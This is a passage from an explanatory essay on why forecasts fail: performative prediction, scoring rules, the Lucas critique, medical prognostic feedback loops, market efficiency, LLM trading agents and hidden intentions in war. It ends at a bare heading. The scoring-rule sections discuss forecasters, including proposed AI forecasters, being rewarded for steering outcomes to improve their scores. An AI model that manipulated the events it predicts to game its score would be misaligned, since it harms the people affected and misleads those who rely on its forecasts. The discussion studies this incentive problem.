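Grunberg and Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied to this kind of pessimism in separate papers in 1954. They asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction in advance and publish a forecast that would still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Simon's paper dealt with elections.

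Let $x$ be the published forecast and $f(x)$ the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if $x = f(x)$, which mathematicians call a fixed point. At $x = 0$ the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at $x = 1$ it can't be above it. If $f$ is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, at least one value of $x$ must therefore be a correct forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several forecasts published together.

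Suppose a candidate's supporters become complacent when forecasts look good, so that a published vote share of $x$ leads to an actual share of

$$f(x) = 0.6 - 0.3x.$$

Suppose a candidate's vote share is $0.6 - 0.3x$ when a pollster publishes a forecast of $x$. Publishing 50% would lead to 45%, publishing 45% would lead to 46.5%, and publishing 46.5% would lead to 46.05%. The correct forecast equals the share it produces, so $x = 0.6 - 0.3x$, which gives $x = 0.6/1.3$, or about 46%.

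To find this number directly, the pollster has to know $f$, which, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, includes knowing how far the public will believe the forecast. If only half as many voters took notice, the response might be $0.6 - 0.15x$. The correct forecast would then be 52%, and in a two-candidate race the pollster would have to predict a different winner. So although the theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists, a real forecaster may never find it.

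Another objection is that votes come in whole numbers, so real vote shares jump. This hardly matters in a large electorate if each small change in the forecast affects only a few voters. Large jumps are a more serious problem. Suppose officials prevent an event whenever its published probability is above 50% and otherwise let it happen. Every published forecast is then wrong, because the event is certain after a forecast of 50% or less and impossible after a higher one.

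No published probability is correct in this case, even though the forecaster knows what the officials will do. The forecaster gets the lowest possible Brier score, 0.25, by publishing 50%, and more data or computing power would not lower it. The forecaster could still give the officials a correct conditional forecast that the event will happen unless they act.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

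*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which change the outcomes they are meant to predict. In its example, a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers often retrain models when the data change, but if the bank retrains its model on the resulting loans, the new data will partly reflect the effect of the model's earlier forecasts.

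Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Retraining chooses the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

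$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

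For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that the data must change less than the model does. In the poll example $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, which is why each error was 30% of the one before. If the response were $f(x) = 1 - x$, $\varepsilon$ would be 1, and each error would be as large as the one before. A forecast of 50% would still be correct, but a pollster who published 40% would see 60%, then publish 60% and see 40%, and keep alternating between the two.

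Above the threshold, a better algorithm may not help much. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient general method exists for such problems. A stable forecast of a single number is easy to find, because someone who knows $f$ can keep halving the interval that contains the fixed point. But a forecast of many numbers that affect one another can be computation-limited even if the forecaster knows exactly how people will respond.

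Choosing forecasts at random avoids some of these difficulties. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an efficient method that runs a learning algorithm for many rounds, saves the model from each round and then picks a saved model at random for each new forecast. These forecasts are calibrated even if outcomes jump in response to them, provided the tests of calibration don't depend on tiny differences between forecasts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) guarantees stability without assumptions about how people respond, including when forecasts change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes.

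Calibration is weak evidence that a forecast is useful when the forecast affects the outcome. In the example with the officials, a forecaster could publish 49% half the time and 51% the rest of the time. The event would happen half the time, matching the average forecast. But the Brier score would be 0.26, slightly worse than always publishing 50%, and anyone who treated the two forecasts as roughly the same would learn nothing about when the event would happen. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes even when other forecasts would do much better.

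A stable forecast can also score worse than a dishonest one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a known feature of the coin raises the chance of heads from 50% to 70%, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is then stable, because heads comes up 75% of the time, and its expected Brier score is 0.188. A forecast of 83% is overconfident, because it raises the chance of heads to only 77%, but its expected score is better, at 0.183. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which improves the score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

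Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning, which fits a model to the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world to make it easier to predict. The error rate alone is not enough to tell which a forecaster has done. Perdomo and colleagues show that when forecasts have little influence, the stable model and the best-scoring one must be close together, so a forecaster has little to gain from steering.

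### When the forecaster helps choose the outcome

A continuous response guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

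$$f(x) = x - 1.5\,(x - 0.1)(x - 0.6)(x - 0.9).$$

The newspaper would be right if it published 10%, 60% or 90%. The table adds a forecast of 100% and the expected Brier score of each:

| Published probability | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest and accurate, but the 90% forecast would probably ruin the bank, while the 10% forecast would probably leave it safe. The newspaper might not realise it was choosing between them. If it kept updating its forecast to match the resulting risk, a starting forecast of 55% would drift down to 10%, and one of 65% would drift up to 90%.

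Palacio-Vera explains why bank runs and traffic jams behave differently. Depositors in a bank run are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, while drivers avoiding traffic are "hermits", who do the opposite. If a group of trackers fully believes a forecaster, they will do whatever the forecast leads them to expect of one another. In Palacio-Vera's model, a correct public forecast is then possible even when no correct private one is. With enough hermits, the group settles into a single pattern that the forecaster can't choose.

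The last row of the table shows a risk of paying forecasters for accuracy. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, as it does when the Brier score is used for an ordinary coin toss. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. Without that assumption, a newspaper that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a run was certain. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs some rules that avoid this in a simple model.

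Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, sometimes gives the best score to a different forecast when only one forecast is correct. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. The cases were artificial, so this figure is weak evidence of how far real forecasters would exaggerate.

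Changing the scoring rule helps only in theory. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like, but the rewards then have to vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents for accuracy near 50% to millions of dollars near 67%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. A more practical solution is to reward forecasters only for matching the outcome probabilities, not for changing them. A prediction market with many small traders roughly does this, because each trader has too little influence to gain from steering the outcome. The market's forecast should then be close to a fixed point, though not necessarily the one people would prefer.

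### The Lucas critique

Governments can make a forecasting model fail by basing policy on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that many statistical relationships in economic data depend on people's expectations, which depend on policy. When a government changes policy to exploit such a relationship, people's expectations change and the relationship may disappear.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

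$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is expected inflation. For decades, inflation has varied around 2% and people have expected 2%. An economist looking at the data will find that each extra point of inflation comes with half a point less unemployment. The government then decides to raise inflation to 6%, and the economist's equation forecasts unemployment of 3%. That may be right for a while. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the country is left with higher inflation.

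More data from the old policy would only have given a more precise estimate of the misleading relationship. Lucas wanted economists to build models on things that should stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. These models depend on describing people's behaviour correctly, and a simpler statistical model may still forecast better while policy follows its usual pattern. The critique matters most for forecasts of an unfamiliar policy's effects.

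### How large the effects are

The effect of election forecasts on turnout is one of the few effects of forecasts on what they predict that researchers have measured. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote, and on average they expected the candidate to get 56.5%. Others read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, a forecast based on the same polls, and on average they expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote. Giving the forecast as a probability of winning therefore made a fairly close race seem lopsided.

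The researchers then had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. Voting cost \$1, and each player won or lost \$2 depending on whether their team won. When the published chance of victory was 20 percentage points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 points. At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9 points, with a confidence interval from 3.6 to 10.2. Forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect.

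It is unclear how much this would change a real election. Suppose 60% of people would normally vote and a candidate leads by 52% to 48%. If turnout fell by 6.9 points among the leader's supporters alone, the leader's share would drop to about 49% and the leader would lose. If turnout fell equally on both sides, the result wouldn't change. The game showed no sign that it mattered which side the forecast favored, though the survey found that win probabilities increased people's certainty most when their preferred candidate was ahead.

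Evidence from real elections supports an effect on turnout but doesn't isolate the role of forecasts. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories that used to vote after mainland exit polls were published, which lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. Exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than forecasts do. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight mistakenly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the US House. Betting odds on a Republican win rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The faulty forecast evidently changed what traders believed, but it came too late to change many votes.

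In medicine, a forecast can determine who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The hospital uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

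The usual checks can miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. When the hospital starts using the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, average survival falls from 50% to 40%. Yet the model looks better on a standard measure of discrimination, the chance that a random survivor had a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This chance rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because patients with bad forecasts now die more often.

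A calibration check would show that 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours were surviving, instead of the predicted 40%. But if the hospital simply retrained the model, it would be stable and still harmful, because its forecast would fall to 20%, match the new data and seem to justify withholding treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed any outcomes, so it was useless for treatment decisions. A useful model of heart attack risk might become less accurate, because doctors would treat the patients it rated high-risk and prevent some of the heart attacks.

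These results come from proofs and simulations, so they don't show how often real hospitals harm patients in this way. That frequency is hard to measure because acting on a forecast can remove the evidence that it was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support after predicting a poor outcome. All of these patients die, including any who would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when a patient would have died anyway. A patient's death doesn't show which kind of prophecy occurred.

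Such forecasts can also persist after the facts that supported them have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, doctors won't find out when better machines could save them.

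### Forecasters inside the system

Karl Popper gave a more general argument against predicting history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict by rational methods what people will discover, since anyone who could state a future theory in full would already have it. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

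The argument works against detailed forecasts of ideas that don't yet exist, but forecasters often don't need that detail. Someone can predict that batteries will become cheaper without knowing how to build them. Other forecasts depend mostly on knowledge that people already have. The specialists who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons in 1997 didn't need to foresee any new physics, and a forecast of the number of pensioners in 2050 depends mainly on people who are already alive. Popper accepted that social scientists could make some predictions, but he rejected the belief that history as a whole follows laws that make its course predictable.

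Popper also argued that no predictor can calculate all of its own future results in advance. This is a problem for forecasters who influence what they forecast, because a complete simulation of the world would have to include the simulation itself. Predicting a system from the outside is easier. Lohse discusses models of segregation in which the only way to find out where people will end up is to simulate their moves one by one. That still counts as prediction, because a computer can finish long before real people move. But a computer can't finish a full simulation of its own work before doing that work. In practice, forecasters rarely need to simulate their own work in full. A pollster, for example, has to know how voters respond to a published number, but doesn't have to predict every step of the calculation that produced it.

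In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a person who wants above all to avoid being predicted, and who therefore works out what the forecaster will predict and does the opposite. Scriven argued that if this person knows the same facts and laws as the forecaster and has the same computing ability, the forecaster must fail, even if human behaviour is completely determined.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the two sides can't both have enough time to calculate. The forecaster has to finish working out what the chooser will do, including the chooser's calculation about the forecaster, and the chooser has to do the same in reverse. Either could succeed with enough of an advantage over the other, so the forecaster isn't necessarily the one who fails. Their reply assumes that the forecast stays hidden. If the forecaster announces it, the chooser can do the opposite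 without calculating anything, like the officials who responded to a published probability.

### What secrecy fixes

Keeping a forecast secret prevents people from reacting to it. A secret forecast could correctly predict what the contrary chooser will do, or that the officials will let an event happen. But it is still subject to all the limits on predicting coins, weather and growth, because secrecy doesn't supply missing facts or prevent later shocks. It also can't help the people who could have benefited from a public warning.

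Keeping a forecast secret also doesn't stop it from changing the outcome if someone acts on it. The loan applicant may never see the bank's estimate but still has to pay the higher interest rate. The cancer patient loses the chance of radiotherapy whether or not anyone mentions the model. Other people may also guess a secret forecast from the actions of those who have it, as traders do when they adjust prices and opponents do when they try to predict each other.

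Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposal to have AI forecasters predict what would happen in a world that their forecasts couldn't influence. One way to test such forecasts is to withhold some of them at random and score only those. Hospitals could try something similar with existing records. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. But those patients may differ from the rest in ways that the records don't show. To find out whether a model helps patients, a hospital would have to choose at random which doctors see the model's forecasts, then compare their patients' survival with that of the other doctors' patients.

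## Why competition removes predictable profits

When traders act on a forecast of a share price, even a secret one, their buying or selling pushes today's price towards the forecast until nobody can profit from it. Price changes can therefore be unpredictable even when the events behind them are predictable.

### A share that should rise tomorrow

Suppose a share costs $100 today, and careful analysts can work out that it will be worth $110 tomorrow. They buy to make the $10 gain. Owners who have made the same calculation refuse to sell for $100, so the price climbs to $104 and then $108. Buying stops just short of $110, where the remaining gain only covers trading costs and some compensation for risk. Nearly all of the predicted rise therefore happens today. The price will still move tomorrow, but mostly because of news the analysts could not foresee.

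A repeating price pattern disappears when traders try to profit from it. If shares always rose on Fridays, traders would buy on Thursdays, which would raise Thursday's price and shrink Friday's gain.

A predictable fall is harder to remove because traders have to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* points out that the usual argument depends on short selling being as easy as buying. Under the New York Stock Exchange rules it describes, the lender of the share kept the proceeds of the sale and paid no interest on them, so a short seller gained only if the share's total return was negative. A share that everyone expected to return 2% while similar ones returned 8% could therefore stay overpriced, as long as enough owners held on to it.

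### What Samuelson proved

The economist Paul Samuelson turned the argument into a theorem in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. Take a futures contract, which fixes a price now for wheat to be delivered in December. If its price $P_t$ always equals the best forecast of December's wheat price from the information $I_t$ available at the time, then

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1} - P_t \mid I_t] = 0.$$

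The same reasoning applies to a single forecaster, who should raise a forecast today if they expect to raise it tomorrow. Traders already know past price changes, so those changes can't help predict the next one. Samuelson also covered prices that grow at a constant average rate, which allows for the return investors require for holding shares.

The theorem assumes that traders anticipate prices properly, so it can't show that real traders do. The price of wheat can still be predictable under the theorem. It may reliably fall after every harvest, but the December contract will already reflect that in spring. Even the size of a price change can be predictable. Traders may know that a company's shares will move sharply on the day of a court ruling without knowing in which direction. A share price can be erratic because traders have already used what they know about the company, so an erratic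 price doesn't mean that they know nothing.

### Why some profit has to remain

If the share already cost $110 when the analysts began work, their research would earn them nothing. They would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect what they could have found out.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this paradox. The return on a risky asset is $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. Any trader can pay $c$ to learn $\theta$, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$. Traders who don't pay can try to infer $\theta$ from the price, because informed traders bid it up when $\theta$ is high. But the asset's supply also varies randomly, so a high price may only reflect low supply.

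As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more of $\theta$, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. If some traders pay and others don't, the market settles where both groups do equally well. At that point

$$\frac{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(u \mid \theta)} = e^{2ac},$$

where $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side is the squared error of a forecast made from the price alone, divided by that of an informed forecast. If $ac$ is 0.05, the forecast from the price has 10.5% more squared error. Halving the cost of research cuts this to about 5%. Making the supply more random doesn't change the ratio, because it attracts just enough extra research to compensate.

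Without any randomness in supply, the price would reveal $\theta$ to everyone, so nobody would pay to learn it. But if nobody learned it, the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by paying to learn it. The market would therefore have no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for a special case with normally distributed returns and one particular attitude to risk, but the incentive they describe applies much more widely. Competition can remove most of the profit from research, but not all of it as long as research costs money.

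### Exchange rates

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested several plausible economic theories of exchange rates against a random walk, which here means a forecast of no change. Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's value against the German mark, the yen, the pound and a basket of currencies between November 1976 and June 1981, re-estimating every model each month. They gave the economic models a large advantage by supplying the actual later values of variables such as interest rates and incomes.

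The table shows typical errors, roughly in percent, from a version of the test that used price levels instead of money supplies. "Best model" is whichever of three economic models had the smallest error in that column.

| Dollar against | No change, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
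| Pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Basket | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

Other versions occasionally beat "no change", but never consistently across currencies and horizons.

Competition explains only part of this failure. Traders already know today's interest rates, so those rates shouldn't help anyone predict the next move. But the models used next year's interest rates, which no trader knew, so a good theory should have produced better forecasts. Meese and Rogoff suspected, among other things, that the models measured expected inflation badly and relied on unstable relationships between money, income and interest rates.

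The theories now fit the data better. The model in Engel and Wu's *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (2024) explains between 24% and 38% of the variance in the dollar's monthly changes against seven currencies since 1999. A similar model explained only 5% to 14% between 1973 and 1998. Engel and Wu think the fit improved because central banks began to target inflation credibly, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. The model still fits the yen and the Swiss franc poorly.

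That model explains each month's change using interest rates and financial stress from the same month, so a trader would have to forecast those first. Engel and Wu's *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century* tests whether the dollar can be forecast one, three and five years ahead. The current exchange rate at first seemed to predict later changes well, but after correcting for small-sample bias, Engel and Wu found little evidence against a random walk. Economists can now explain much more of the dollar's movement after it happens, but it isn't clear that they can predict more of it.

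Engel, Mark and West (2007) argue in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think* that beating a random walk is too strict a test, since a typical model should itself have little power to forecast changes in exchange rates. Rogoff's *Comment* (2008) on their paper maintained that models that robustly beat the random walk from a month to a year ahead were still very hard to find. Both claims can be true, because a model can describe what moves a currency without helping anyone trade it profitably.

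### What happens to a published pattern

Share prices allow a more direct test because researchers publish patterns on known dates. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 variables that studies had found to predict which shares would outperform. For each variable, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

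This strategy earned an average of 0.582% a month in the period that the original study covered. McLean and Pontiff estimate that, compared with that period, the monthly return was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the period and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

Some of the original patterns were probably flukes, which researchers are bound to find if they test enough variables. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that flukes could explain, because some traders would have heard about the research before publication. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them. Consistent with this, trading in the affected shares increased after publication, as did short selling of those predicted to do worse. Profits also held up better where shares were risky or hard to trade, which would have discouraged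 investors from trading on the patterns.

The effect of publication itself is less certain. Trading rules found by mechanically searching old data have kept about 51% of their original return in later years, compared with 53% for published predictors. Some of the decline might therefore have happened without publication, although a mechanical search may produce more flukes. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that more recently published strategies have lost more of their risk-adjusted performance, with the loss rising by five percentage points for each later year of publication. Faster competition would cause this, but so would researchers searching the same data more thoroughly over time.

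### Language models as traders

Language models can read headlines much faster than analysts can, and early attempts to predict returns with them looked promising. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey, cites work by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which ChatGPT predicted short-term share returns from headlines without special training in finance. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) used ChatGPT to identify good and bad news in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1996 to 2022. A high share of good news tended to precede higher monthly market returns, while investors seemed to absorb bad news fairly efficiently. But a model trained on text from later years may have learned from that text how the market reacted, just as other models had memorized past interest rates.

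Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, took more care to prevent this. Six models traded through a rally, a bear market and a crash in the US. They saw each headline only after the minute it was published, and traded each period both with names and without. In 91 runs, none earned significant alpha, the return beyond what comes from exposure to the whole market and to common investment styles. Such exposure accounted for a median 78% of the return. The models bought the shares with the most positive news but earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines, as expected if prices already reflected the news.

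Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A single live contest lasting a few weeks may therefore rank models mostly by luck.

AI agents have mostly done badly in live trading too. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two groups of them in cryptocurrency markets. The first group, with 3,505 accounts, traded users' real money in 12 speculative tokens for 21 days. The second traded mostly simulated money at live prices from June to August 2026. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices, and the second lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders. In *LiveOption* (2026), AI agents trading options typically lost money in every kind of task. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest in trading US shares with simulated money,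 and concludes that a model that can explain finance won't necessarily trade profitably.

These results are decent evidence that a general-purpose model does not beat a large market just by reading the news. They are weaker evidence about the best private systems, because a firm with a profitable system has little reason to enter it in a public test.

### Prediction markets and the $35 account

Prediction markets are smaller, so mistakes in their prices should last longer. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a contract pays $1 if an event happens. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four Kalshi markets and let a small, weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, trade in them. The model lost 2.77% of its money, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. The model lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts, not because it picked worse trades. It lost about 5 cents per contract, and the random program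 lost about 6.

Profit therefore depends on more than the forecast. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an AI's forecasts fixed and changed only which bets it made, how large they were and how it limited risk. These changes materially improved the results, though the sample was modest.

The size of the market also matters. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what traders would have earned by betting on election forecasts based on polls. None of the forecasting models would have made money against Kalshi's prices in the presidential contests, which attracted more than $200 million, but one clearly would have in individual House races. The House contracts had existed for only six days and accounted for less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's elections. Even in the national presidential race, someone who bet against Kalshi's prices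 by trusting those on Polymarket, a rival exchange, would have earned 73 cents per dollar. That is a single election, so the gain may have been luck.

Founders themselves report the most spectacular profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a startup founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another startup, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. The blogger believes both claims but mentions no audit of either. Founders whose systems lost money are also less likely to talk about them. The claims may well be true, but they deserve much less weight than a record that outsiders can check.

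The Kalshi founder said he could not do it again with the $2 million because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Repeating the gain, a factor of about 57,000, would have turned the $2 million into $114 billion.

A strategy that works for $35 can fail for $2 million. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1. Sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 40 cents, another 1,000 at 45 cents and the rest at 50 cents or more. A trader with $35 can buy 87 contracts at 40 cents and expects to make $8.70, a return of 25%. A trader with $2 million can buy all 2,000 contracts priced below 50 cents but expects to make only $150 from them, less than 0.01% of the $2 million.

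Simulated trading can hide this limit. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models with real accounts often failed to trade because nobody would take the other side at their price, while orders in simulated accounts always went through. An AI can partly get around the limit by betting on hundreds of small markets every week, which few people have time to do, but it still runs out of mispriced contracts.

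### Accuracy and edge

A trader can profit by being only slightly more accurate than the price. If an event's true chance is $q$ and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs $m$, a buyer expects to make $q - m$, before fees. The price, read as a forecast, has an expected Brier score only $(q - m)^2$ worse than the best possible. For the contract at 40 cents with a 50% chance of paying, the price scores 0.26 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, but a buyer expects a 25% return on the first few contracts.

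Highly accurate forecasts can also earn nothing. If a forecaster and the market both correctly give an event a 97% chance, the forecaster expects an excellent Brier score of 0.029 but no profit. When rivals adopt the same forecasting tool, their trades push the price of the 40-cent contract towards 50 cents. Everyone else gets a more accurate price, but the first trader's return disappears even though that trader's forecasts are as good as before.

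Trading results are a poor measure of how far ahead anyone can predict. An AI may make a fortune by being only slightly better than its rivals, or make nothing despite being very accurate if it is no better than the market. FutureSearch's system answered one of Astral Codex Ten's questions in five minutes for $8. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, research that cheap makes prices more accurate and leaves less profit for the people who do it.

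## Hidden intentions and deliberate unpredictability

Traders make prices hard to predict as a side effect of seeking profit, but opponents in a war, a negotiation or a card game often try to be unpredictable. A forecast of an opponent's next move can fail because the opponent is hiding a fact, hasn't decided yet, or is choosing at random on purpose. Espionage can uncover a hidden fact but not a decision that hasn't been made yet.

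### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts call hidden facts "secrets" and questions that nobody can answer yet "mysteries". Nye (1996) explained the difference to a US commission in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, after chairing the National Intelligence Council. The size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile was a secret, because a spy could steal it. Whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later was a mystery, because Yeltsin didn't know either. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, adds that the answer to a mystery depends on how a large number of factors will interact.

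A lack of information limits what an analyst can say about both secrets and mysteries. Spies and satellites can help with a secret because someone already knows the answer, but even a perfect spy would have to forecast the answer to a mystery.

The UK's Butler Review of 2004, quoted in Geopolitic.ro (2024), treated an enemy's intentions as knowable in principle, but held that analysts can only judge how a leader would react in given circumstances. Spies can discover an intention only once someone has formed it. Before that, they may find a war plan, but the plan does not prove intent, because armies plan for many wars they never fight.

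Deliberate randomness also limits prediction. Suppose a general will toss a coin tomorrow to choose between two roads. A spy who learns this today can do no better than give each road a 50% chance. After the toss, the choice is a secret that the spy could discover.

### Why states hide their resolve

War destroys lives and property, so both sides should prefer to agree on the likely result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each state more than $30 is better for both than war.

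Fearon argues that rational states may still miss such a deal because they have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. Two fully rational states with the same facts should agree on their chances of winning, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one knows something the other doesn't. In practice, analysts with the same facts can also disagree because war is complicated, and better analysis could reduce this computation-limited part of the disagreement.

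A simple version of Fearon's model shows how a hidden fact creates a calculable risk of war. State A demands a share of the $100, and state B can only accept or fight. War costs A $20. It costs B $10 if B is resolute and $40 if B is reluctant, so fighting is worth $40 to a resolute B and $10 to a reluctant one. B accepts any demand that leaves it at least as much as fighting would. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is resolute.

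| A's demand | Resolute B (30%) | Reluctant B (70%) | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Accepts | Accepts | $60 |
| $90 | Fights | Accepts | 0.3 × $30 + 0.7 × $90 = $72 |

A's best choice is to demand $90 and accept a 30% risk of war, even though demanding $60 would certainly avoid war. If A thought B was more likely than not to be resolute, A would demand only $60.

An outside forecaster who knows everything A knows should put the risk of war at 30%. As with the 70% coin, thinking harder can't improve that forecast. B knows its own costs, so it can predict the outcome with certainty.

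A can't learn whether B is resolute by asking. A reluctant B keeps $10 if it admits its reluctance but $40 if A believes it is resolute, so both types claim to be resolute. Fearon shows that a signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks that might deter a less resolute state. States can send such signals by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public commitments that their leaders would be embarrassed to back down from. But these signals often work by raising the risk of war, so they can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

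Genuine warnings can look like bluffs. On 18 July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders gave the warning little weight, but Russia went to war.

States also hide their strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50%, so at least one estimate was badly wrong. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe the Japanese if they had said so. Other states exaggerate their strength. Treverton suggests that US analysts might have done better on Iraq's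 weapons if they had asked whether Saddam Hussein feared his neighbours enough to boast of weapons he didn't have.

### War in the error term

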